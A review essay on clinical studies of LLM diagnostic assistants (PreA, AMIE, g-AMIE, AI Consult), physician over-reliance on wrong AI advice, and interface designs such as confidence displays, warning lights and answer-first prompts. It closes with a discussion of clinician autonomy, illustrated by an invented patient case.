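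When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong and physicians could see it, their first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time. In the other consultations, the researchers ran the assistant unseen in the background, and physicians made the same mistake 38.8% of the time. The 55.8% figure therefore overstates over-reliance, and the best estimate of the display's effect is the 17-point difference. That difference was not statistically significant, and the interval (−2.7 to 36.8) is consistent with no effect or one twice as large.

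The published counts suggest that showing physicians the assistant's suggestions raised their agreement with right and wrong ones about equally. When the assistant was right, the physician's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 73 of 89 consultations (82%) if the physician could see the suggestion and in 47 of 73 (64%) if not. When the assistant was wrong, the unadjusted figures were 57% and 40%. Written explanations had a similar effect in experiments by Marusich and colleagues and by Kayser and colleagues.

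None of the physicians could look anything up, with or without the assistant. In Goh and colleagues' 2024 diagnostic trial, the controls could use their usual reference sources, and the physicians given GPT-4 did hardly any better. Some of the 12 points may therefore come from having any help at all. Consultations with the assistant also took 10.7% longer, adding about 35 seconds to an average of five and a half minutes.

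At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant. Three independent physicians scored the diagnoses without knowing which consultations had used the assistant, and the researchers published their data and code. Those are good safeguards against biased scoring, but they can't correct for the study's use of hard cases with no reference sources, which probably favours the assistant.

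In an exploratory analysis, the assistant raised accuracy by 44 points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 in the easiest quarter. Both figures are probably exaggerated, because Cusacovich and colleagues ranked the cases by how well unassisted physicians had done on them. A case that a few physicians missed through bad luck counted as hard, then looked easier with the assistant. Good luck can likewise make a case count as easy and then look harder with the assistant.

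Real transcripts would also be messier, since virtual patients don't reproduce pain, anxiety, poor memory or interruptions well. The virtual patient and the assistant ran on versions of the same model, which may have made the patient's descriptions unusually easy for the assistant to interpret.

### A chatbot that prepares referrals

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of PreA, an assistant that interviews patients, at two busy hospitals in western China in early 2025. PreA ran on a small version of GPT-4. Many patients in China go straight to a hospital specialist without a referral from a primary care doctor. The researchers randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without it. They analysed results for 2,069 people, about a fifth of whom were carers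 answering for a patient.

Patients spent about three and a half minutes answering questions on a phone. PreA then wrote a report containing the history, one to three possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatment. The 111 specialists read the report on the patient's phone just before the consultation, for an average of 15 seconds. The researchers used the phone to stop specialists from copying the report into their notes. For patients who had not used PreA, the report contained only their age and sex.

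| | PreA alone | No PreA |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of consultation | 3.14 min | 4.41 min |
| Specialists' rating of the report's help with care (out of 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |
| Patients' rating of ease of communication (out of 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |

All three differences were statistically significant, and help from staff made no clear difference. The shorter consultation is the most convincing result because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. After subtracting the extra 11 seconds of reading, a specialist saved about 65 seconds per patient, while the patient spent three and a half minutes. This is probably worthwhile in a hospital where people wait more than half an hour.

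The ratings are weaker evidence, because almost any report would be more helpful than one with only age and sex, and patients knew whether they had used PreA. The trial also didn't measure whether the specialists' diagnoses were right, so it can't show whether the time they saved was useful.

### Did the reports change what specialists decided?

A specialist who spends 15 seconds on a report that names a diagnosis might simply adopt that diagnosis. Tao and colleagues looked for signs of this by training a program to tell from a physician's note whether the patient had used PreA. They took 576 notes for patients who had used PreA and 300 for patients who hadn't, trained the program on two-thirds of the notes and tested it on the rest.

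The program scored 0.57 on F1, which combines the share of PreA notes it found with the share of its PreA labels that were correct. About 66% of the notes were PreA notes, so labelling them by coin toss would also score about 0.57. Tao and colleagues call this result compelling evidence that specialists did not directly adopt PreA's content.

It is reasonable evidence against copying. If specialists had borrowed PreA's phrases or begun to write much fuller histories, their notes would have had a recognisable style, which the program might well have detected. But copying was already difficult because the specialists read the report on a phone.

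The test could easily miss a change in doctors' decisions. Suppose PreA persuades one doctor to change a diagnosis from pneumonia to embolism, and another to do the reverse. Each note would look ordinary, and the overall mix of diagnoses would stay the same. The program had no information about what either doctor would have written without PreA. The researchers also found no significant difference in the number of diagnoses, tests or treatments, but swapping one diagnosis for another doesn't change the count. With fewer than 600 training notes from 24 specialties, the program might have missed even a consistent effect.

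Other results suggest that the reports had some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 72 found PreA useful for clinical decisions, and 63 of those 72 named its diagnostic suggestions among its most valuable features. PreA's diagnoses agreed with the specialists' notes in 67% of cases and rarely conflicted with them. In most of the remaining cases, the specialist had recorded no diagnosis.

High agreement could mean that PreA was usually right or that specialists usually followed it. Cusacovich and colleagues' method could separate these explanations. Patients in the comparison group would also talk to PreA, but their specialists would not see its report. If those specialists reached the same diagnoses as PreA just as often, the report probably hadn't persuaded the others.

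### AMIE in a Boston clinic

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversations. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 real patients who had urgent appointments at a Boston primary care clinic in 2025. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first half of the study and the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash for the second.

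Patients typed their answers to AMIE at a computer up to five days before the appointment. AMIE took a history, summarised it so that the patient could correct it, and named possible diagnoses to discuss with the clinician. A physician watched every chat live over a shared screen and had to stop it if, for example, the patient was very distressed or might come to harm.

The supervisors never had to stop a chat, but with only 100 chats, the true rate of chats that need stopping could still be nearly 4%. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, so Mrs Ellis would not have been in the study. Supervisors added or corrected something three times, once because AMIE had described a past operation as a future one. In Mrs Ellis's case, that mistake would remove the fact that points most strongly to a clot.

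Research staff emailed the clinician a transcript and a summary, which included the possible diagnoses. Clinicians reported in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%) that they had no chance to review either document before the visit. They returned no survey for the other 38 patients, so the true share is uncertain. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's record system, and some clinicians complained that the email arrived outside their usual preparation time, so they had to review the same patient twice. When a trainee saw the patient, only the trainee received the documents, although a senior doctor oversaw the final plan.

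In the other 44 surveys, clinicians rated AMIE's preparation as helpful in 75% of cases and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. In interviews, they said visits had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. This may save time, but a doctor who is checking an existing account may be less likely to think of a disease it leaves out. Several supervising physicians also gave interviews, and their concerns included anchoring.

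AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of 98 cases. It was among the first three in 75% and at the top in 56%. A panel determined the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks after the visit, without seeing AMIE's output. But in 52 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the panel relied heavily on the judgement of clinicians, many of whom had probably read AMIE's list. If the list influenced them, AMIE would look more accurate than it was.

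Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians could use AMIE's interview, the patient's record and a physical examination, while AMIE had only the interview. Every patient used AMIE, so the study had no comparison group to show whether AMIE improved care.

*Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of AMIE designed for follow-up care with 21 primary care physicians in a simulation. Patient actors played 100 cases, each with three visits by text chat. Specialists judged AMIE's plans appropriate in 95%, 96% and 98% of cases at the three visits, compared with 72%, 80% and 81% for the physicians. They also found its treatment recommendations precise enough in about 95% of cases,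 compared with about 65% for the physicians. AMIE did less well on difficult multiple-choice questions about medicines, where it scored 58% and physicians scored 48%, even with reference material available.

Several differences could explain why AMIE's advantage did not appear in the clinic. The simulated cases were based on published guidelines, and many of the ratings measured how closely a plan followed them. As in the trials of GPT-4, the scoring may have favoured an LLM's thoroughness. The clinic's physicians could also examine their patients. No physician worked with AMIE in the simulation, so the simulation doesn't show how AMIE's plans would affect a clinician's decisions.

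### Holding back advice until a physician reviews it

The Boston patients saw possible diagnoses before their own clinician had assessed them, while a physician watched each chat. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested a version called g-AMIE that doesn't need a live observer. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and took the patient's history, but was instructed not to give any individual diagnosis or treatment advice. A second AI agent checked each reply for advice before the patient saw it. When one patient actor asked whether the problem could be cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry but declined to discuss specific possibilities.

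After the interview, g-AMIE drafted a clinical note and a message to the patient. The reviewing physician, who remained responsible for the decision, saw the full transcript, the note and the message side by side. The physician could edit the note and the message, then approve the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Twenty experienced primary care physicians reviewed 60 cases played by actors. They also reviewed the same cases handled by early-career physicians and by a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, all under the same ban on giving advice. The reviewers did not know who had conducted each interview.

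| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Right diagnosis ranked first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93% | 83% | 80% |

The human groups were doing an unfamiliar job without training, so their scores are a poor guide to their normal work. The reviewers' judgments are more useful. They found that about 40% of the sections they read needed clinically important edits, most often in the plan. They added tests or more urgent care, removed invented details and cut g-AMIE's long justifications for its diagnoses.

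Independent physicians found little sign that this work improved the result. The quality of g-AMIE's diagnoses rose after editing in only 4 of the 60 cases and fell in 13. This may be partly because a good draft has more room to get worse than to improve, and the two groups of physicians may also have disagreed about what a good note contains. In 43% of cases, the independent physicians thought the reviewer had not edited the patient's message appropriately.

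Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers consistently corrected invented details. As with chart summaries, omissions are harder to catch. In one case, g-AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and its note gave reasons why gallbladder inflammation was less likely. A reviewer who read only the note would find that reasoning plausible.

A reviewer is even less likely to notice a question that g-AMIE never asked, because the answer isn't in the transcript either, and editing can't supply it. g-AMIE covered 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, compared with 40% and 52% for the human groups, though even a good clinician wouldn't ask about every sign on such a list.

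Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than physicians in an earlier AMIE study spent on a full text consultation. The saving could be smaller in practice, because most consultations are spoken and talking is usually faster than typing. g-AMIE's long notes took slightly longer to review than the human groups' notes, and reviewers found the work demanding. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the g-AMIE study and the Boston study, and it employs all the g-AMIE authors.

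Delayed review is convenient for physicians but would be dangerous for some patients. If Mrs Ellis described her symptoms to such a system at home, she would need an ambulance, but a doctor would only read her answers later. In interviews, reviewers said they wanted more flexible ways to escalate a patient's care and make contact directly. A ban on individual advice therefore needs an exception for emergencies.

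### How the interview shapes the evidence

A vignette gives a model all the facts at once, but in an interview the model gets only what its questions bring out. In CRAFT-MD, a test in which an AI agent plays the patient and answers a model's questions, models diagnosed less accurately from conversations than from complete vignettes. Conversation made little difference in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, probably because the simulated patient began with a detailed account of the history, symptoms and findings, which left the models little to ask. Real patients rarely begin that way, so CRAFT-MD's result is probably a better indication of how models would perform in a real interview.

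A model's early guesses can also limit what it finds out. AMIE chose questions partly according to its current list of diagnoses, and Brodeur and colleagues used another Gemini model to check how that list changed during the Boston chats. When AMIE finished with the right diagnosis, its list was already much more accurate after the first exchange and improved with further questions, but further questions did not help when it finished with a wrong one. AMIE may have failed to ask about diseases that weren't on its list, or those cases may have been harder. AMIE's confidence grew during the conversation either way, so a doctor could infer little from it about whether the diagnosis was right.

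Tao and colleagues made a second version of PreA by training it further on 515 recorded consultations from Chinese clinics, which typically lasted only a few minutes. This version learned the local way of speaking, but also the shortcuts of rushed doctors. In simulated interviews, it left out recommended questions, including some about age and sex, and gave no diagnosis in 30% of cases, even though one was needed.

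Patients may already have a diagnosis in mind and begin by typing, for example, "My chest infection is back." A simulation of biased patients tested how such beliefs affected six models from 2023 and 2024. Each simulated patient mentioned all the facts but stressed those that fitted a wrong diagnosis, and kept to that diagnosis throughout. The models then chose from four answers, so guessing would score 25%.

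| Model | Accuracy with a neutral patient | Accuracy with a biased patient |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 73% | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61% | 36% |

The strongest models lost the least, so current models may lose even less. But these patients never withheld a fact, whereas a real patient who is sure she has a chest infection may not mention her knee. The Boston study may not have tested this problem properly. Its patients knew someone was watching, which may have made them less likely to argue for a diagnosis they had found online.

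Telling the six models to look out for bias did little to help them. Accuracy rose by 10 to 39 points for most of them when the researchers gave the finished conversation to o1-mini, a reasoning model, and used its diagnosis instead. The researchers attribute the gain to separating talking from diagnosing. But the original models had also made their diagnoses after the conversation, using the full record, so the gain may have come from using a better model. Having o1-mini conduct the interview as well would help settle this.

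When an assistant's report includes the patient's own theory of her illness, the doctor can anchor on it as a diagnosis, as can happen with a triage note. Developers could reduce this risk by having the assistant quote the patient's belief separately from her symptoms and list important questions it did not ask. For example, if the report said "Patient thinks this is a chest infection. Not asked: recent operations, leg pain or swelling", the doctor would know what to ask first.

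## Wrong advice and designs that warn against it

A hospital can try to protect Mrs Ellis from wrong AI advice by training her doctor to check it, or by changing the interface to make the doctor more likely to check. Qazi and colleagues in Lahore ran a randomised trial relevant to training, then another that tested a warning display.

### Trained physicians who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the first trial, conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. For each one, they could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, use ordinary reference sources, or do both.

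Half the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Unchanged advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
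|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The raw differences are slightly smaller, at 11.6 and 14.4 points. Scores also varied more in the group with errors (standard deviation 30.5, against 19.7), as one would expect if physicians caught some errors and followed others.

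These averages understate the effect of wrong advice because they include three cases in which both groups received the same sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the three cases with wrong advice would be about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. If the 30% who never consulted ChatGPT were also unaffected, the loss in reasoning among those who did would be about 40 points on these cases (28 ÷ 0.7). Both estimates are rough, but they suggest a large effect.

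### What a group without AI would have added

It is tempting to read the 28 points as the harm done by the errors. But the comparison group had correct advice on those same cases, so the physicians who saw errors also missed out on help that the others received. The gap has two parts:

gap = (score with right advice − score without AI) + (score without AI − score with wrong advice)

The first bracket is the help they lost, and the second is the harm. A group without AI would have supplied the missing number. Suppose physicians scored 85% on these three cases with right advice and 57% with wrong advice:

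| Hypothetical score without AI | Help lost | Harm done |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 28 points | none |
| 70% | 15 points | 13 points |
| 80% | 5 points | 23 points |

The trial's results are consistent with both rows. In the top row, physicians who got wrong advice did no worse than they would have without AI, so a hospital could reasonably introduce the tool and work on its accuracy. In the bottom row, wrong advice misled physicians who would mostly have been right without it, so the hospital would have a safety problem.

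Measuring clinicians' accuracy without AI makes it possible to tell how much of the gap between good and bad AI is harm and how much is lost benefit. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians judged whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They were 73% accurate on vignettes without AI. A standard image model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% with explanations, and a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11 points. Without explanations, the gap between the two models was therefore about 14 points, about 11 of which were harm from the biased model. With an LLM, lost benefit could account for more of the gap, because LLMs can often suggest correct diagnoses that the doctor would miss.

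*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that also compares correct suggestions with wrong ones. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The gap was considerably smaller for very experienced readers, who were right 82.3% and 45.5% of the time.

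### Does AI training help?

The Lahore trial shows that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after a 20-hour course. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have lost 14 points, or 25. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, since all 60 participants had AI training.

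To measure the benefit of training, researchers would have to assign the course at random and then give all participants both right and wrong advice. They would need to report results for each, since a course that teaches suspicion could also make doctors reject more good advice. Some teachers now add practice to the lectures. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students had a lecture on AI's limitations and then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. This seems a sensible way to teach students to check a chatbot's advice, though those who haven't yet worked on the wards have little knowledge to check it against.

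The effects of training also have to last. In the trial, half the advice in one group was flawed, so an alert physician could have become suspicious by the third case. A doctor whose chatbot has been right for two months has seen no recent errors to prompt that suspicion.

### A traffic light beside the advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), the second trial, tested an on-screen reminder. The 72 AI-trained physicians received six vignettes with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured light.

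According to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three LLMs each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the light's colour. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it is 100%, and orange otherwise. The raters are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of them is the model that gave the advice.

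Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the display helped under these conditions, though the benefit could be anywhere from trivial to large. In March 2026, the registration still listed a target of 50 participants (Syfrah, 2026). A larger sample gives a more precise result, provided the researchers did not decide to extend the trial after seeing early results. The two cues appeared together, so the trial can't show whether the light did more than the accuracy statement.

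The 7.6 points are an average over three cases with sound advice and three with flawed advice, so they don't show how the warnings affected each group. The warnings might have raised scores by 15.2 points on the cases with flawed advice and left the others unchanged. Or they might have raised scores by 20.2 points on the cases with flawed advice and lowered them by 5 on the others, because physicians rejected good advice. If only 10% of the advice were wrong, the warnings would raise the average score by 1.5 points in the first scenario but lower it by 2.5 points in the second (0.1 × 20.2 − 0.9 × 5).

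A hospital therefore needs the separate results to predict how the display would work with its own chatbot. The researchers planned to compare the effect across the three colours, which would help, but the abstract reports only the overall difference.

### When the light is wrong

A warning system can fail by showing green or orange beside wrong advice, or red beside right advice. The thresholds make the second error fairly easy. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 90% and the three models give a recommendation ratings of 95%, 90% and 80%. The average is 88%, so the light is red, and a doctor who takes red to mean "wrong" would discard advice that is probably right by all three ratings.

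A green light beside wrong advice should be rarer, since it requires complete confidence from all three. But it would be more dangerous, because it would give the doctor a reason not to check the advice. According to the registration, a standard safety warning stays on the screen even with a green light, though people tend to stop reading a warning that never changes.

The trial probably tested the light on the kind of error it catches best, because the researchers inserted the error into a model's recommendation. A rater that can solve the case itself will often detect that the altered recommendation differs from its own answer. When ChatGPT makes a mistake unaided, GPT-5.1 has already accepted the wrong answer, and the other two models may accept it too because they learned from much of the same medical text. If all three take Mrs Ellis's cough and faint shadow for pneumonia, their agreement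 is not independent confirmation. A fair test would use errors the model made itself and report how often each colour appeared beside right and wrong advice.

### Putting doubt into words

A simpler design shows the model's confidence in its advice. This helps only if the figure is calibrated, so that advice given with 80% confidence is right about 80% of the time. The figure also has to vary between cases. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and shows "80%" on every answer, the figure is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the doctor decide which answers to check.

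The evidence here comes mostly from lay people. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores led participants to rely on a model more when it was more likely to be right. The participants' decisions did not become more accurate, partly because they and the model tended to do badly on the same cases. A low score is useful only if the reader can reach the answer another way.

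In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 lay people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search tool. Participants agreed with the tool less and were more often right when its answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title. Impersonal doubt, such as "it's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

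For clinicians, the closest evidence comes from the Lahore team's second trial, which showed the rating with colours and an accuracy figure. Confidence displays take almost no time to read and probably annoy people less than any other safeguard. Their main drawback is that doctors reject some good advice when a right answer is marked as uncertain. Developers can reduce this by including the reason for the uncertainty. "Less certain because the notes do not mention her legs" gives Mrs Ellis's doctor something to check, while "70% confident" only affects how inclined she is to agree.

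### Making the user answer first

Interface designers use the term cognitive forcing for features that interrupt quick acceptance of advice and make people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three kinds with ordinary AI advice. One hid the AI's suggestion until the user clicked for it. Another asked for the user's own decision first and then allowed a revision. The third made the user wait before the suggestion appeared.

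The study's 199 participants were lay people recruited online, who chose substitute ingredients to reduce the carbohydrate in a meal. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, though people still followed some wrong suggestions. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, and participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. In a hospital, the safeguard may therefore do least for the staff who most need it, and low ratings in a satisfaction survey would be a reason to remove it.

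In trials, asking clinicians to answer before seeing the AI's advice has changed their behaviour more clearly than their accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, answering first made physicians less deferential to the AI, and Columbia DBMI notes that the researchers had not expected order to affect experienced clinicians so clearly. But neither that experiment nor Everett and colleagues' trial found that answering first raised average accuracy, and it takes extra time.

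Average accuracy is a poor test of this design because independent judgement helps mainly in the few cases where the AI is wrong. When the AI is right, committing to a diagnosis first can do harm. A doctor who has typed "pneumonia" may defend it when the AI correctly suggests a clot.

The Lahore trials also cast some doubt on the mildest kind of cognitive forcing, which hides advice behind a click but doesn't help the doctor judge it once it is open. Their physicians had to choose to open ChatGPT's recommendation, much like the participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study who clicked to see the suggestion. In the first trial, errors in the recommendations still lowered the physicians' scores by 14 points.

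### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that recommendations are part of the problem. A recommendation asks the user to accept or reject somebody else's conclusion, so she has little reason to consider the alternatives. He proposes *evaluative AI*, in which the user chooses the hypotheses and the system supplies the evidence for and against each one without recommending one.

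One way to calculate such evidence is a measure called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a finding e, it is:

w = log₂ [ P(e if h is true) / P(e if h is false) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative weight counts against it. In the earlier invented example, where pneumonia is the only alternative to embolism, recent surgery has a weight of +2.6 (log₂ 6) and a cough with a raised temperature has one of −1 (log₂ ½). The display would show Mrs Ellis's doctor both numbers under "embolism" and the same numbers with opposite signs under "pneumonia". The doctor herself would have to combine the weights with the starting odds, which reflect how common each disease is. Those odds are 0.25, or −2 on this scale, so the total is −0.4, which corresponds to the same 43% probability as before.

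The display shows the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the doctor doesn't have to find an error in a finished argument.

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the approach by showing weights of evidence to lay people. Participants made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than when given a recommendation, but they slightly more often failed to use it when it was right. There is little good evidence on clinicians using the approach for diagnosis. The closest design in the physician trials is Everett and colleagues' table of points for and against each diagnosis, but their system also gave its own ranking, so the trial didn't test the same approach.

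The approach has a particular weakness in medicine. If the doctor must supply the hypotheses, the system can't help when she hasn't thought of embolism. If the system suggests them, its list becomes a kind of recommendation, and the radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study often followed the first item when the list was wrong. A reasonable compromise for an emergency department would be to show evidence on a few dangerous diagnoses in a fixed order, whether or not the model rates them as likely. Even that would take longer to read than a single suggestion such as "pulmonary embolism", and a tired doctor might look only at the evidence for the diagnosis she already favours. An LLM that writes the evidence itself, instead of calculating weights from data, can also bias it, as when GPT-4V reported signs of melanoma in a harmless mole.

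### Interrupting only when something looks wrong

The designs so far require the doctor to do something in every case, but AI Consult, a tool at the Penda Health clinics in Kenya, stays in the background until it finds a problem. Most of the clinicians there are clinical officers, who are not doctors but see patients on their own. The clinicians type their notes as usual, and GPT-4o checks the notes for gaps and possible mistakes. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a traffic light. Green means the check found no problem, yellow offers guidance on a small one, and red alerts the clinician to a critical one.

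WEMU reports a case in which a clinical officer thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert box advised her to check his heart because his pulse was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She had already formed her own opinion, and the alert gave her something to check at the bedside instead of an argument to accept. The design therefore includes a form of cognitive forcing without requiring an extra step.

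Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared clinicians with and without the tool. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes the model, and others for Penda. Sofi, in *Kenya Study Shows AI Cut Medical Errors but Exposes Deeper Implementation Challenges*, gives the main results from nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Independent physician reviewers found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without it, even though the tool is designed to interrupt only when necessary. A clinic with a full waiting room would notice an extra 3.4 minutes per patient.

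Clinicians also initially ignored more than 35% of the critical alerts. Penda's managers responded by tracking ignored alerts and coaching staff. According to Sofi, two patients died during the study, and both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the alerts. In one case, the clinician had ignored several red alerts.

However, ignoring an alert is sometimes reasonable. As an invented example, suppose 50 of every 1,000 visits contain a serious mistake, and the tool flags 40 of those along with a tenth of the other 950. Clinicians would see 135 red alerts, 95 of them false. Staff who learn that most alerts are false will start to dismiss them, including the correct ones. Raising the threshold for an alert would reduce false alarms, but the tool would miss more mistakes. This trade-off applies to any tool that looks for rare mistakes.

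### The randomised trial in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested the tool in a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). ReachMD reports that the researchers assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same record system without it. Assigning clinicians instead of patients kept officers from using what they had learned from the alerts when treating patients in the comparison group.

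Six Kenyan family physicians graded the notes and judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better with AI Consult. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* also describes the tool as safe. The grades may somewhat overstate the tool's benefit, because AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, which could make care look better in the notes even if the patient received the same treatment.

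The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included death and symptoms that did not resolve. It occurred in 2.2% of cases with the tool and 2.0% without it, a difference of roughly ten patients if the groups were about equal in size. WEMU, however, reports a 23% decrease in failures with the tool. That figure may come from an adjusted analysis, which can reverse a small raw difference. The effect was not statistically significant, and the trial did not find that patients were better off with the tool.

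The study was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. By the usual formula, that is roughly enough to detect a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better whatever the clinician writes, so even a large reduction in mistakes can change few outcomes. The tool costs about four cents per patient, so a very small benefit could justify the price, though that excludes clinicians' extra time.

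These are the strongest results for any design in this section because the clinicians were treating real patients. But the results provide little evidence of how clinicians respond when the tool is wrong. The most likely harm comes from a green light or no alert. If a triage nurse has recorded Mrs Ellis's cough and temperature but not her operation, a background check may find nothing wrong with a plan to treat pneumonia. The doctor would then feel reassured even though the software lacked the most important fact. A more accurate display would list what the software had checked and what was missing from the notes, instead of showing "OK".

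## Clinician autonomy, responsibility and oversight rules

The clinicians in Kenya could ignore any alert, and in nearly all the physician trials a human gave the final answer. Policies on medical AI often treat that as enough, even though software can select the case, summarise it and present arguments for a conclusion before the doctor decides.

### Four meanings of autonomy

Clinician autonomy, the ability to form and act on an independent professional judgement, has at least four parts. *Freedom to override* is the power to reject the AI's advice without punishment. *Independence of judgement* means the clinician reaches her own view of the evidence. *Control over evidence* means she decides which facts to collect and look at. *Retained skill* is the ability to do the work without the AI.

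Suppose Mrs Ellis's hospital uses an assistant that interviews patients, summarises their records and discusses cases with doctors. It has asked Mrs Ellis about her cough but not about operations. Its summary is headed "likely pneumonia", opens with her two earlier chest infections and omits her knee replacement. The doctor asks why the pulse is so fast, and the assistant replies that infection often raises the pulse. She asks whether such a faint shadow can explain the low oxygen, and it replies that early pneumonia can look mild on an X-ray. Both replies are true, and the doctor presses "accept", although a "reject" button of the same size is next to it.

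The hospital's records would show only that the doctor was free to override the assistant at any point and didn't. But she had lost control over the evidence before she arrived, because the assistant chose the questions and left out the operation. She lost independence when she read the assistant's diagnosis before forming her own, and it then gave her only arguments in favour of that diagnosis. Her skill would fade more slowly, and after two years of such consultations she might find it harder to think of a clot when the system is down.

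A reject button protects only a doctor's freedom to override the AI. Asking for the doctor's diagnosis before showing the AI's helps keep the doctor's judgment independent, access to the full record helps doctors control what evidence they consider, and regular practice without the AI helps them maintain their skills.

*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, 2026) uses a model of autonomy that Schulz and Harrison proposed in 1986. The model has seven components. Four are clinical: accepting or refusing patients, control over diagnosis and treatment, control over how others evaluate care, and control over other professionals. The other three are choice of specialty and workplace, control over earnings, and control over the type and amount of work.

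The four parts in Mrs Ellis's case fall mainly under diagnosis and treatment, but the wider model includes pressures that a study of an interface would miss. A hospital that audits how often each doctor departs from the AI's advice puts pressure on doctors not to override it, even if the software stays the same. Grosser quotes a physician who expected health insurers to push doctors to listen to AI.

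### What clinicians want to keep

That physician was one of seven from two German hospitals who had used an AI tool for choosing antibiotics in sepsis. Most did not expect to lose autonomy, and all thought that physicians should remain the decision-makers. Yet some expected AI to erode skills or encourage over-reliance, and a few said that disagreeing with it would make them doubt their own competence. These answers are compatible if the physicians took "losing autonomy" to mean losing the final decision. All the harms they named concerned clinical judgement, and the benefits they named were saving time and having more time for patients. The interviews were short and were mainly meant to test the questions.

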